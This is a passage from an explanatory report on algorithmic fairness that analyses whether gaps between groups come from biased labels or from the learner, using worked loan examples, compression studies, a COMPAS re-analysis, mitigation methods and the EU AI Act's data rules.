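where n is the number of examples from the group, and α, β and δ are constants for that group. The first term shrinks as n grows, and δ is the floor that remains. Suppose the error is 0.10 + 1/√n for group A and 0.15 + 2/√n for group B. With 100 examples from each group, the errors are 20% and 35%. With 10,000 they are 11% and 17%. Ten of the original 15 points came from having too few examples, and the other five will remain however many the developer collects. If a more flexible learner can lower a group's floor, the old learner was at fault. If no learner can, the likely causes are uninformative features or faulty labels.

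### Why the recorded data are not enough

The bank's files list 30% of women as creditworthy. Perhaps half of the women would repay, and loan officers marked down 40% of those who would. Or perhaps only 30% would repay, and every entry is correct. The files are identical in both cases. If officers only ever mark people down, then for every set of features

recorded rate = true rate × (1 − share of good payers marked down)

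The files contain only the left side of this equation, the recorded rate, so any true rate between that and 100% fits, given a suitable rate of marking down. The files would be the same in both cases, so switching learners, changing group shares and plotting errors would give the same results. More data or a cleverer method would not help either.

With an assumption about the truth, one can choose between explanations that fit the data equally well. Suppose officers mark down all creditworthy women with the same probability, and women with some set of features are certain to repay. The files will list these women as creditworthy more often than any others, and they will fall short of 100% only because officers marked some of them down. If the highest recorded rate for any set of features is 60%, the officers mark down 40% of creditworthy women. But if no set of features guarantees repayment,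 the files could be accurate, and 60% could be the true rate for the most creditworthy group.

*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) describes several ways to estimate the rate of label errors, all of which need assumptions of this kind. It argues that a constant error rate is unrealistic in the setting it studies, and notes that under one of the weaker assumptions the estimate may approach the true rate arbitrarily slowly. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) proposes one training method that requires the error rates in advance and another that relaxes this requirement.

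The alternative is to check the labels against another source, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they used laboratory tests to see whether medical costs reflected illness. Sometimes no such source exists. *Fair-OBNC* (2024) points out that some decisions, such as refusing a loan, make the true label impossible to obtain, yet measures of bias and methods for reducing it typically treat the recorded labels as correct. A second source is useful only if it does not share the faults of the first.

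### Bias, variance and noise

Chen and colleagues also provide a way to divide a difference in error rates into parts. They call the error of the best possible prediction noise. Bias, in the statistical sense, is the loss from the learner's usual prediction compared with the best one, where the usual prediction is the one the learner gives for most training samples. Variance measures how far the learner departs from its usual prediction when the sample changes. For each group,

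error = noise + bias + variance

so the gap between two groups is the sum of the differences in these three parts.

With squared error, the parts add up directly, but for yes-or-no decisions, noise and variance need weights, which can be negative. Suppose that 80% of applicants with certain features repay, so the best prediction is to approve them all and the noise is 20%. If nine in ten training sets lead the learner to approve them, its average error is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 26%. That is more than the 20% it would have if it always approved them, so its instability does harm. If nine in ten training sets lead it to refuse them, its average error is 74%. Instability then lowers the error from the 80% it would have if it always refused them, because its usual answer is wrong.

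Each part has a different remedy. A difference in bias suggests that the learner is not flexible enough to fit both groups. If the difference is in variance, the developer needs more examples from the group with the less stable predictions, and if it is in noise, the developer needs new features. Chen and colleagues proved that without new information, a model can offset a difference in noise only by adding bias or variance compared with the best predictor.

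The table applies the decomposition to three earlier examples, using a cut-off of one half and counting errors against the recorded labels.

| Example | Error in group A | Error in group B | Source of the gap | Remedy indicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group B has the reverse pattern, and the model has no interaction term | 0% | 100% | Bias | A more flexible model |
| Credit history is right 90% of the time for A and 70% for B | 10% | 30% | Noise | More informative features |
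| The files mislabel 60% of qualified people in B | 0% | 20% | Noise | More informative features |

The last remedy is wrong. The best predictor of the faulty files rejects everyone in group B, including the 20% of the group whom the files correctly list as qualified. The decomposition counts these mismatches as noise, although one can already tell from the features exactly who is qualified. A new feature could reduce the noise only by helping to predict which people the officers had marked down. Chen and colleagues exclude historical bias in the labels from the scope of their method, so the method cannot replace a check against outside evidence.

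They tried the method on the Adult census data, using a random forest without gender as an input. The forest missed 45% of high-income women and 39% of high-income men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut this kind of gap by 40%, and they estimated from fitted curves that more data could not reduce it below about 4 percentage points. The gap in false positive rates, which were 11% for men and 3% for women, was already at its estimated minimum of 8 points. More data of the same kind would therefore reduce the first gap slightly but not the second.

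It is harder to tell how much of a floor is noise. One method estimated the noise at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women, which suggests that men's incomes are harder to predict. But another method put the noise for the same men at no more than 4%, well below the first range. Comparing two models trained on the same data partly avoids the problem. With squared error, the noise is the same for both models and cancels out, leaving only differences in bias and variance. With yes-or-no decisions, the noise does not cancel exactly, because its weight depends on the model.

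To find out which new features might help, Chen and colleagues looked for subgroups with unusually large gaps between women and men. Among managers and executives, the forest missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men. In all other occupations, it missed 54% of the women and 46% of the men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded features may explain managers' salaries better for men, in which case classifying managerial jobs more finely could help.

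Another test used the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients to predict deaths in hospital. Neither a group's size nor its death rate reliably indicated its error rate. White patients made up 71% of the sample but did not have the most accurate predictions. Black and Hispanic patients had very different error rates, although their death rates were similar, at 10.9% and 10.3%. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% between ethnic groups, so a developer might start with those patients when looking for missing information.

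### What happens when only the learner changes

Model compression is a good test of the learner's contribution because developers compress models to save memory and computing time, without meaning to change what the models do. Pruning removes some of a network's weights, and quantisation rounds the weights so that they can be stored with fewer bits.

Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained networks to recognise blond hair in the CelebA photographs. Pruning 95% of the weights reduced overall accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the new errors were unevenly distributed. The post-pruning rates in this table were calculated by applying the paper's percentage increases to the original rates.

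| Error | Men, original | Men, pruned | Women, original | Women, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly labelled blond | 0.9% | 1.4% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| Blond hair missed | 62.7% | 67.9% | 19.1% | 26.8% |

Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression consistently amplifies the unequal treatment of under-represented groups. They emphasise the first row, where the error rate rose by 50% for men and 6% for women, and connect this with the training pictures, of which 0.85% showed blond men and 14% showed blond women. A shortage of blond men should show up most clearly as a failure to recognise them, but the rate of missed blond hair rose by only 8% for men, compared with 40% for women, and the gap between them narrowed from 44 points to 41. The experiment shows that pruning redistributes errors even when overall accuracy barely changes, but whether it amplifies a bias depends on the measure.

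*Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023), a later study of the same photographs, also found mixed effects. Removing 99.5% of the weights raised the study's measure of bias amplification from 1.9 to 8.6 for the label "big nose", but lowered it slightly for "big lips" and "blond hair".

Hooker and colleagues also suggest a way to find affected cases when nobody has recorded people's groups. They trained thirty networks at each level of compression and identified the pictures whose most common answer differed from that of thirty uncompressed networks. With 90% of the weights removed, there were 3,229 such pictures. Rare attributes were over-represented in these pictures, and the uncompressed networks also did badly on the same pictures. A person can inspect these pictures instead of the whole collection.

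Quantising a language model can change its answers even though the model isn't retrained. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compared ten models with fifty quantised versions on thirteen tests of social bias. Overall bias scores were about as likely to fall as to rise. But even where a score did not change significantly, up to 21% of the individual answers switched between biased and unbiased. Most changes occurred where the original model's uncertainty was high. Those answers changed 10% to 20% of the time, while confident ones changed less than 2% of the time on most tests. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 51% and 49%, a small rounding error can reverse its choice.

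These switches did not cancel out within every group. In the quantised versions of one model, Qwen 2.5 14B, biased answers became 10.3% less common in questions about short people and 7% more common in questions about men. The direction varied between models, so the study gives little reason to think that quantisation favours a particular group, but it does show that an audit of the original model may not apply to the compressed one. About 2% of the overall scores changed significantly when weights were stored in 8 bits, compared with 9% to 13% for the 4-bit methods.

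Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, found a slight tendency towards more stereotyping in generated answers, especially under heavy compression. In the most extreme case, a Llama model reduced to 3 bits per weight, the bias score on questions whose text gave no basis for an answer rose from 3.8 to 13.0. Yet on another test, the share of sentence pairs in which the model assigned a higher probability to the stereotyped version fell from 73% to 67%, closer to the ideal of 50%. That may reflect damage to the model rather than greater fairness, because random choices would also score 50% and the model's accuracy on a general knowledge test had dropped from 63% to 43%.

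In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) changed the learner more thoroughly in experiments with face recognition. They trained 29 network architectures on gender-balanced parts of two photograph collections, CelebA and VGGFace2, and varied the loss function, optimiser and learning rate, for a total of 355 training runs. For each test photograph, they counted how many pictures of other people the network ranked as more similar to it than a picture of the same person. Their main measure of unfairness was the difference between the average counts for men and women.

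This difference varied widely between networks and was only weakly related to overall error. Among reasonably accurate networks, its correlation with error was 0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2, so choosing the most accurate network would not reliably give a fair one. An automated search for better designs produced a network for VGGFace2 with a smaller gender difference than the most accurate existing network (0.23 against 0.27) and nearly the same error (3.7% against 3.6%).

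Dooley and colleagues conclude that bias is inherent in the architectures, and they cite earlier work in which networks with random, untrained weights had disparities similar to those of trained ones. No training data could have caused those disparities, but the test photographs could have if one gender's pictures were harder to match, which can happen even with equal numbers of men and women. Their own experiment shows that the choice of learner affects the size of the gap, but not that the gap comes from the learner alone. The architectures that offered the best combinations of accuracy and fairness also differed between the two datasets, so a network's design alone does not determine how fair it is.

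### An attempt to divide the bias in COMPAS

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, tried to measure both sources of bias in one case. They analysed COMPAS, the reoffending score that ProPublica investigated in 2016. Their data contain 60,789 scores from 1 to 10, divided equally among the risks of reoffending, violence and failing to appear in court.

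They first asked how race affects a person's score when everything else is the same. One of their measures comes from *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019), which calls a decision "fair on average causal effect" (FACE) if

E[Y(Black) − Y(not Black)] = 0

Here Y(Black) and Y(not Black) are the scores the same person would receive if Black and if not Black, and E is the average over everyone. Nobody can observe both scores, so the method weights people to make the two groups comparable. If 60% of the people with certain features are Black, each Black person with those features counts 1/0.6 times, or about 1.7, and each other person counts 1/0.4 times, or 2.5. A second measure averages the effect over Black people only, and the researchers estimated it by matching Black people with similar people from other groups. Their third method, a causal forest, uses many decision trees to sort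 people into similar sets and compares scores within each set.

All three methods showed higher scores for Black people, by an estimated 0.124 to 0.190. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai interpret these estimates as increases of 12% to 19%. The estimates may instead be fractions of a point on the ten-point scale, because the appendix describes converting scores to "high" or "low" only for classification tasks.

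A causal interpretation also assumes that the recorded features include everything else that affects the score and differs between the groups, and that every combination of features occurs in both groups. The first assumption is doubtful here. The article says it controls for criminal history, but its list of variables includes no measure of past offences. The list does include the recommended level of supervision, which probably depends on the score, so comparing people with the same recommendation could hide part of a real difference. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) shows how to calculate upper and lower bounds on FACE when a relevant variable is missing. Without such bounds, the results are better evidence of a difference that the listed features do not explain than of an effect of race.

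To look for bias added by a model, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained logistic regression to predict whether COMPAS had rated each person as high risk. COMPAS gave this rating to Black people 2.07 times as often as to others, and the regression did so 2.66 times as often. An earlier study by Zou and Khern-am-nuai used the same approach on American mortgage decisions and found that a model increased the racial disparity by more than 13%.

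The dataset in this comparison is COMPAS's own ratings, and the model is an imitation of COMPAS. The result is therefore good evidence that an ordinary learner can exaggerate a gap in its labels, but it doesn't show how much of COMPAS's own gap came from the data its developers used. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai infer that COMPAS probably amplifies bias too, because it reportedly resembles logistic regression. The exaggeration may also come entirely from the cut-off. If race is among the inputs and there is no penalty on large weights, logistic regression gives each group an average training score equal to its recorded rate. Comparing these two figures for each group would show whether training or the cut-off was responsible.

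They also compared arrests with other evidence, a check the recorded data alone cannot provide. By one estimate, Black people account for 29% of drug arrests, but in a national survey they account for only 12.5% of illegal drug users. Survey answers can be false, and a drug arrest may be for selling rather than using. But errors in surveys and arrest records have different causes, so such a large disagreement is a reason to doubt that arrests measure offending equally well for everyone.

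The article attributes 79% of the final bias to the dataset and 21% to the model. This is an arithmetic mistake, because 21% is the increase relative to the dataset's disparity, not the model's share of the total. On the article's own scale, the disparity is 0.518 in the dataset and 0.625 in the predictions, so the dataset accounts for 83% and the model for 17%. The split also depends on the scale. If bias is measured by how far the ratio of high-risk ratings exceeds 1, this excess grows from 1.07 in the dataset to 1.66 in the predictions, and the dataset's share is 65%.

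### Can blame be divided at all?

One might object that dividing the error between the data and the learner makes no sense, whatever the scale, because an inductive bias is misaligned only relative to some data. A straight line fits some populations better than others, so asking how much of the error comes from the line and how much from the population may be like asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. Different face-recognition architectures did best on different collections of photographs, which supports this objection.

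The logistic regression that fails a minority with the reverse pattern is a useful test because every result is known exactly. The table shows each group's error rate as group B's share of the population changes. When the groups are equal in size, every score is one half, so the error rates are calculated with ties broken at random.

| Group B's share | Errors in A, no interaction term | Errors in B, no interaction term | Errors in either group, with the term |
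|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 90% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Adding the interaction term removes all the errors, whatever the groups' shares of the data. Changing the shares without adding the term only moves the errors from one group to the other or spreads them over both. Changing the learner and the data separately thus distinguishes their effects. The learner's assumption that x has the same effect in both groups causes the errors, and the groups' shares determine how the errors are distributed between them.

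However, the objection is right about percentages. If the minority followed the same pattern as the majority, the original model would make no errors, so this change in the data would also remove all 100 points of the minority's error rate. Either change alone removes 100 points, and making both still removes only 100. Averaging over the two possible orders would assign 50 points to each change, even though neither actually removes 50.

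The effect of changing one thing is still clear as long as one specifies what stays the same. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about tracing a model's behaviour to particular training examples. Examples that a model encounters late in training influence it more. One method estimates what would happen if developers reshuffled the data and trained again, while another estimates how each example affected the model in the actual training run. The two methods can identify different examples without either being wrong, because they measure different effects. Similarly, saying that the learner added 10 points to the bank's gap means that the gap would be 10 points smaller if the bank kept its files and replaced the learner with one that copied them exactly. It does not predict how large the gap would be if the bank also corrected the files.

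## Which remedies work for which source?

A developer who wants to close a gap between groups can change the examples, or change the model and the way it learns from them. The right choice depends on the cause of the gap. A good remedy for one fault can worsen another, as the bank's mislabelled files show.

### Balancing, reweighting and relabelling

A developer can balance a dataset by collecting more records from the smaller group, repeating the ones already there, or discarding some from the larger group. This helps when a group's estimates are noisy because it has too few records, but it doesn't correct wrong labels. Of every 50 qualified members of group B, the bank's files list 20 as qualified and 30 as unqualified. Doubling group B's records changes these counts to 40 and 60, so the score with the lowest loss for these people is still 0.4.

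Weighting records by group and label together does change that proportion. The standard formula, due to Kamiran and Calders, is

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

and it makes the weighted share of positive labels equal in every group. In the bank's files the two groups are the same size, and the share of people listed as qualified is 50% in group A, 20% in group B and 35% overall. A "qualified" label in group B therefore gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.35 / 0.10, or 1.75, and an "unqualified" one gets 0.81. The best score for qualified members of group B rises from 0.4 to 0.59, which is enough for a loan.

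The formula assumes that the groups should have equal shares of positive labels. If the files were accurate and 60% of these applicants would default, the weights would still be the same and the bank would approve them all.

In *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) compared this formula with weights found by a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters sets of weights and keeps those with the best accuracy and fairness. Across eleven datasets, the evolved weights gave better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, most often when fairness was measured by demographic parity, meaning equal rates of positive predictions across groups. The comparison used held-out records from the same datasets, so it does not show whether either method corrects for wrong labels.

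Correcting the labels requires evidence from outside the files, such as the patients' diagnoses in the health-care example. A bank could lend to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and see who repays, though it would lose money on some of the loans.

### Is a balanced dataset enough?

In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tested balancing on the COCO and imSitu photographs. They discarded pictures until each object or activity appeared about equally often with men and with women. Then they trained a second network, the "attacker", to predict the gender of the person in a picture, either from the picture's true labels or from the outputs of a model that recognises objects or activities. Random guessing would be right half the time. A less accurate model reveals less about gender because it makes mistakes, so they added random errors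 to the true labels until these were as inaccurate as the model. They measured amplification as the attacker's accuracy with the model's outputs minus its accuracy with these corrupted labels.

| Training data | Pictures | Gender guessed from true labels | From corrupted labels | From model outputs | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 22,826 | 67.7% | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 points |
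| COCO, balanced | 6,156 | 53.2% | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 points |
| imSitu, original | 24,301 | 68.3% | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 points |
| imSitu, balanced | 14,684 | 54.0% | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 points |

Balancing removed most of the information about gender from the labels but left amplification unchanged. Wang and colleagues suggest that unlabelled details, which can't be balanced, are responsible. For example, if children often appear in pictures of cooking, a model may use a child as a clue to cooking, and children appear more often with women across the whole collection.

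The comparison is uneven because the attacker received the model's raw scores but only yes-or-no labels, and raw scores can carry information about gender that never affects a decision. The table is therefore better evidence that the model still encodes gender than that its decisions exaggerate a stereotype.

Their own remedy, adversarial training, changes the learner. While the model trains, a second network is trained to predict gender from the model's internal representation of the picture, and the model's loss increases when that network predicts correctly. This reduced amplification by 53% to 67% and lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points.

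Balancing training data by gender has not equalised accuracy in face recognition either. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes experiments in which Albiero and colleagues trained networks on sets of equal size with different shares of women. With equal numbers of men and women, accuracy on a collection of mugshots was 99.2% for white men and 97.5% for white women. With 75% women, the figures were 98.6% and 97.6%, so the gap shrank mainly because accuracy fell for white men.

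A later experiment found a cause in the test pictures. Women's hairstyles more often cover the ears and the sides of the face, which leaves fewer pixels of face to compare. When the researchers selected and masked pictures so that both genders showed similar amounts of face, the network was no more likely to miss a match between two pictures of the same woman than between two of the same man, in both the white and the African American groups. It still confused different women with each other more often than different men. The difference in missed matches came from a feature that carries less information about one group, and changing the number of training examples would not fix that.

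Balancing a training set by ethnicity does not always produce the least biased model. In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) found less bias after training on African faces alone than after training on a balanced set. But measured bias can also shrink because accuracy falls for one group. In *Frequency Matters* (2025), leaving white faces out of a balanced training set reduced the measured bias but greatly lowered accuracy on white faces.

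Another possibility is that these sets were never balanced. Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories*, argue that people who share an ethnic label do not contribute equally to what a network learns about that group. They used a classifier to score how strongly each picture belonged to each of four ethnic groups. In one version of their method, they averaged the scores for each person, found the group with the lowest average, removed its lowest-scoring member and repeated the process. Networks trained on the result were fairer and more accurate than networks trained on equally large sets with equal numbers of people per group. However, any mistakes the classifier makes affect who is removed, and the method removes the people whose appearance fits the categories least well.

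Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, accept that imbalance is one cause of the gaps and look for another in the loss function. A face recognition system declares a match when the similarity of two pictures exceeds a threshold. Operators set this threshold so high that only the most similar pairs of strangers cause false matches. Balancing the data can lower the average similarity between strangers without affecting these pairs. Linghu and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss that pushes apart pictures of different people from the same ethnic group, and one version concentrates on the ten most similar. The added term improved fairness beyond what balancing achieved, and the version that concentrates on the most similar pictures was the most robust to unbalanced data.

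*Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024) gives a theoretical reason for the mixed record. It proves that balancing the data is not equivalent to removing the unwanted dependence from the process that produced it, and that balancing can make fairness worse when combined with regularisation. It also gives conditions under which balancing works, but shows that failures can be hard to predict.

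### Changing the learner

When the bias comes from the learner, the remedy has to remove the particular limit that causes the errors. An interaction term helps the minority with the reverse pattern, longer training helps a network that has not yet learned a small group's pattern, and weaker regularisation helps one that drops rare outcomes. In face recognition, an architecture search by Dooley and colleagues produced networks that were both more accurate and fairer than those produced by existing bias-reduction methods.

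Worst-group training changes the objective. Instead of the average loss over everyone, the learner minimises

max over groups g of (average loss in group g)

so it cannot offset failure on a small group with success on a large one. Sagawa and colleagues tried this in 2019, a year before their study of model size, with groups such as blond men. A large network can fit every training example, so the loss in every group approaches zero and the new objective has nothing left to correct, even if the network does badly on new members of one group. The method worked only once they added a strong penalty on large weights or stopped training early. It then raised accuracy on the worst-off group by 10 to 40 percentage points in three tasks. Strong regularisation increased underestimation in Cunningham and Delany's experiments, so whether it helps a minority depends on whether the model would otherwise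 underfit or memorise.

Idrissi and colleagues found in 2021 that balancing the same groups did about as well as more elaborate methods. Balancing worked here, despite the failures described above, because these groups combine an attribute with a label. Balancing them removes the link between gender and hair colour, which would remain if the data only had equal numbers of men and women.

Changing the data can reduce some faults in the learner. In *Algorithmic Factors Influencing Bias in Machine Learning*, Blanzeisky and Cunningham addressed underestimation by adding counterfactuals, which are altered copies of real examples. One method copies rejected applicants from the disadvantaged group and changes their label to "admitted". The other copies admitted applicants from the favoured group and changes their group to the disadvantaged one. Both methods give the neural network more examples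 of successful applicants from the disadvantaged group to train on.

The number of copies matters a great deal. When the researchers doubled the number of admitted applicants from the disadvantaged group, the second method produced underestimation scores from 0.21 to 3.3, depending on the make-up of the data. A score of 1 would match the records. They then chose the number by cross-validation, which tests each option on held-out parts of the training data. Both methods brought the score close to 1 on simulated applicants, and the second also raised balanced accuracy from 60.3% to 62.8%. On the census records, the second method still overshot by about 10%. Tuning the network's settings with underestimation in mind, without adding any examples, had improved the score by only 2%.

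### When the remedy does not match the fault

Giving the learner more freedom helps when its assumptions are wrong but does harm when the labels are wrong. The table compares two cases from earlier in this report. In the first, group B is a minority with correct labels and a pattern that is the reverse of group A's, and the model has no interaction term. In the second, the groups are equal in size, 60% of group B's qualified members have the wrong label, and the model has no data on group membership. The figures show the share of group B for whom the decision is truly correct.

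| Remedy | Reverse pattern, correct labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| Separate weights for each group | 100% | 50% |
| Worst-group training | 50% | 50% |
| Checking and correcting labels | 0% | 100% |

In the second case, separate weights let the model fit group B's labels more closely, so the score of the group's qualified members falls from the shared 0.7 to 0.4 and the bank refuses them. Agreement with the records rises from 85% to 90%, so a developer who looked only at the held-out test would count this as an improvement.

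Worst-group training fails here for a similar reason. Group B has the higher loss because nobody can predict which of its qualified members the officers marked down. The learner therefore lowers the shared score to fit group B's labels, stopping at 0.5, where the two groups' losses are equal. A bank that requires a score above 0.5 then refuses everyone in both groups. In the first case, the method also gives everyone a score of 0.5, because a model without an interaction term cannot do well on both patterns.

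### Blum and Stangl's recovery result

A fairness constraint can sometimes correct for wrong labels even when no one knows which labels are wrong. Blum and Stangl proved this for equality of opportunity, which requires the model to accept the same share of the positive cases in each group. The learner has only the faulty records, so it checks the requirement on those.

The bank's example has three rules worth comparing.

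| Rule | Errors on A's records | Errors on B's records | Overall | Equal opportunity on the records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept A's qualified members, reject all of B | 0% | 20% | 10% | No |
| Accept the qualified in both groups | 0% | 30% | 15% | Yes |
| Reject everyone | 50% | 20% | 35% | Yes |

The constraint makes the learner pick the second rule, which is correct, instead of the first, which is unfair. The second rule satisfies the constraint because the officers marked down qualified people at random, so those who still have a positive label are a representative sample of all qualified people. The first rule violates the constraint. Rejecting everyone would satisfy it, but would produce too many errors in group A, whose labels are sound.

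The general result also covers records that are missing. Let r be group B's share of the population and η the error rate of the best rule. Let β₊ and β₋ be the shares of group B's positive and negative cases that remain in the data, and ν the share of the remaining positives that labellers mark as negative. The constrained learner recovers the best rule if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

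(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

The first condition ensures that rejecting everyone does not look better than the best rule, and the second does the same for accepting everyone. If group B makes up at most a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a third of the time, both conditions hold however severe the mislabelling, as long as some positive labels remain. In the bank's example, they hold until group B exceeds five-sixths of applicants.

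Other assumptions are harder to satisfy. The best rules for the two groups must accept the same share of people and have the same error rate. Group A's data must be sound, and the faults in group B's data must occur at random within the group. The learner must also have unlimited examples and be able to tell the groups apart. When credit history is less informative about group B, as in the earlier example, the error rates are not equal. The best rule there accepts 90% of the good payers in one group and 70% in the other, so the constraint would rule it out even though every label is correct.

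Similar-looking constraints do not work as well. Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates. The correct rule violates this on the bank's records, where it appears to accept 30 of group B's 80 "unqualified" members and none of group A's. Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates. The correct rule satisfies it in the bank's example, where nobody is missing from the files, but can violate it when qualified people are missing. If half of group B's qualified members were missing, the rule would accept a third of the group's records and half of group A's.

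Reweighting recovers the best rule when the data has only wrong labels or only missing records, but it can fail when the data has both. Suppose a quarter of each group is qualified, and group B has 200 members. Officers mislabel 25 of the 50 qualified people, and 100 of the 150 unqualified people are missing from the files. The files then contain 25 positive labels among 100 records, the same proportion as in group A, so reweighting changes nothing. Half of the qualified people still have the wrong label, so a rule that accepts the qualified fits the data no better than one that rejects them. Requiring equality of opportunity still recovers the best rule.

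Sharma and Deshpande's 2023 paper *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* extended the result to less regular noise and to arbitrary data distributions and families of rules. Its most general version still requires the best available rule to be fair on the true distribution. A developer who adopts the constraint is therefore assuming that this condition holds, and cannot confirm it from the biased records.

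### Which remedies need to know people's groups?

Sara Hooker, who led the study of pruned networks, made the best-known case for looking beyond the data. In *Moving Beyond “Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem”*, Hooker (2021) called it a "surprisingly sticky belief" that a model merely reflects the bias in its dataset. She objected that resampling and reweighting are burdensome, because they require knowing in advance which sensitive features cause the harm and having complete labels for those features and all their proxies. Better choices in a model's design could be less of a burden than gathering this information.

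The children in the cooking pictures illustrate Hooker's point. But most of the learner remedies in this section need group labels too. Adversarial training needs them to train the second network, worst-group training needs them to calculate each group's loss, and equality of opportunity needs them to compare acceptance rates. Linghu and colleagues used ethnic labels to choose which pictures to push apart, and Dooley and colleagues used gender to decide which architectures were fair.

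A developer can increase capacity, train for longer or weaken regularisation without group labels. Hooker's argument is strongest for these remedies, although the developer still needs some labels to check whether they worked. Idrissi and colleagues found that group information mattered more for choosing among trained models than for training them, which suggests that a small labelled test set may be enough.

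Other methods don't need group labels. They give more weight to examples that the model gets wrong, assuming that many of these come from a neglected group. This approach fails when the training labels are wrong. In the bank's files, the model's loss among qualified people is largest for those whom officers marked down, so the method would give extra weight to the false labels.

Arriagada-Bruneau (2026), in *Bias in the Machine?*, objects to the search for technical remedies itself. The paper argues that treating bias as a separable flaw in a system turns questions about institutions and power into engineering problems and leads people to equate fairness with a zero on some statistical measure. It cites a study of a language model that recommended research grants, in which bias against Black applicants persisted after the researchers balanced the data and removed explicit signs of identity.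 Balancing also lowered the value of recommendations for Asian and Hispanic applicants. Arriagada-Bruneau instead proposes "bias management", in which institutions are responsible for continuing oversight suited to the place where a system is used, with repeated review.

The critique does not refute the results about particular remedies, and Arriagada-Bruneau agrees that mitigation matters. It is strongest on the choices that come before any remedy. Even if a reoffending score came from perfect labels and a faultless learner, a court would still have to decide whether to detain people because of a forecast. A bank has to decide what it owes its applicants before it can choose between the two readings of its files, or between equal approval rates and equal error rates. The critique is less useful to a developer who has made those decisions and needs to know why a model fails one group.

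### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for the data behind "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring. Training, validation and test datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. Providers must examine them for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. As adopted, the article also let providers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. This addresses part of Hooker's problem, since privacy law often restricts the labels needed.

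Ceccon and colleagues point out that the law does not specify how to do any of this. It also emphasizes representative data, but in their experiments wrong labels did more damage than missing people. A provider using the bank's files could meet a numerical standard of representation and still refuse every qualified member of group B. The duty to avoid errors would apply, however, if someone could show that the labels were wrong.

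These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026).

Article 10 is about datasets, so it may not cover a bias that the learner adds. For example, the records of the minority with the reverse pattern are representative and error-free, yet logistic regression misclassifies every member of that minority. Other parts of the Act cover such a case less directly. Article 9 requires providers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, whatever their source. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and, for systems that keep learning in use, measures against feedback loops. Neither article mentions inductive bias or limits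 the gap between groups. How far they apply to bias from the learner will depend on technical standards and on regulators, who cannot enforce the high-risk requirements before the new dates.
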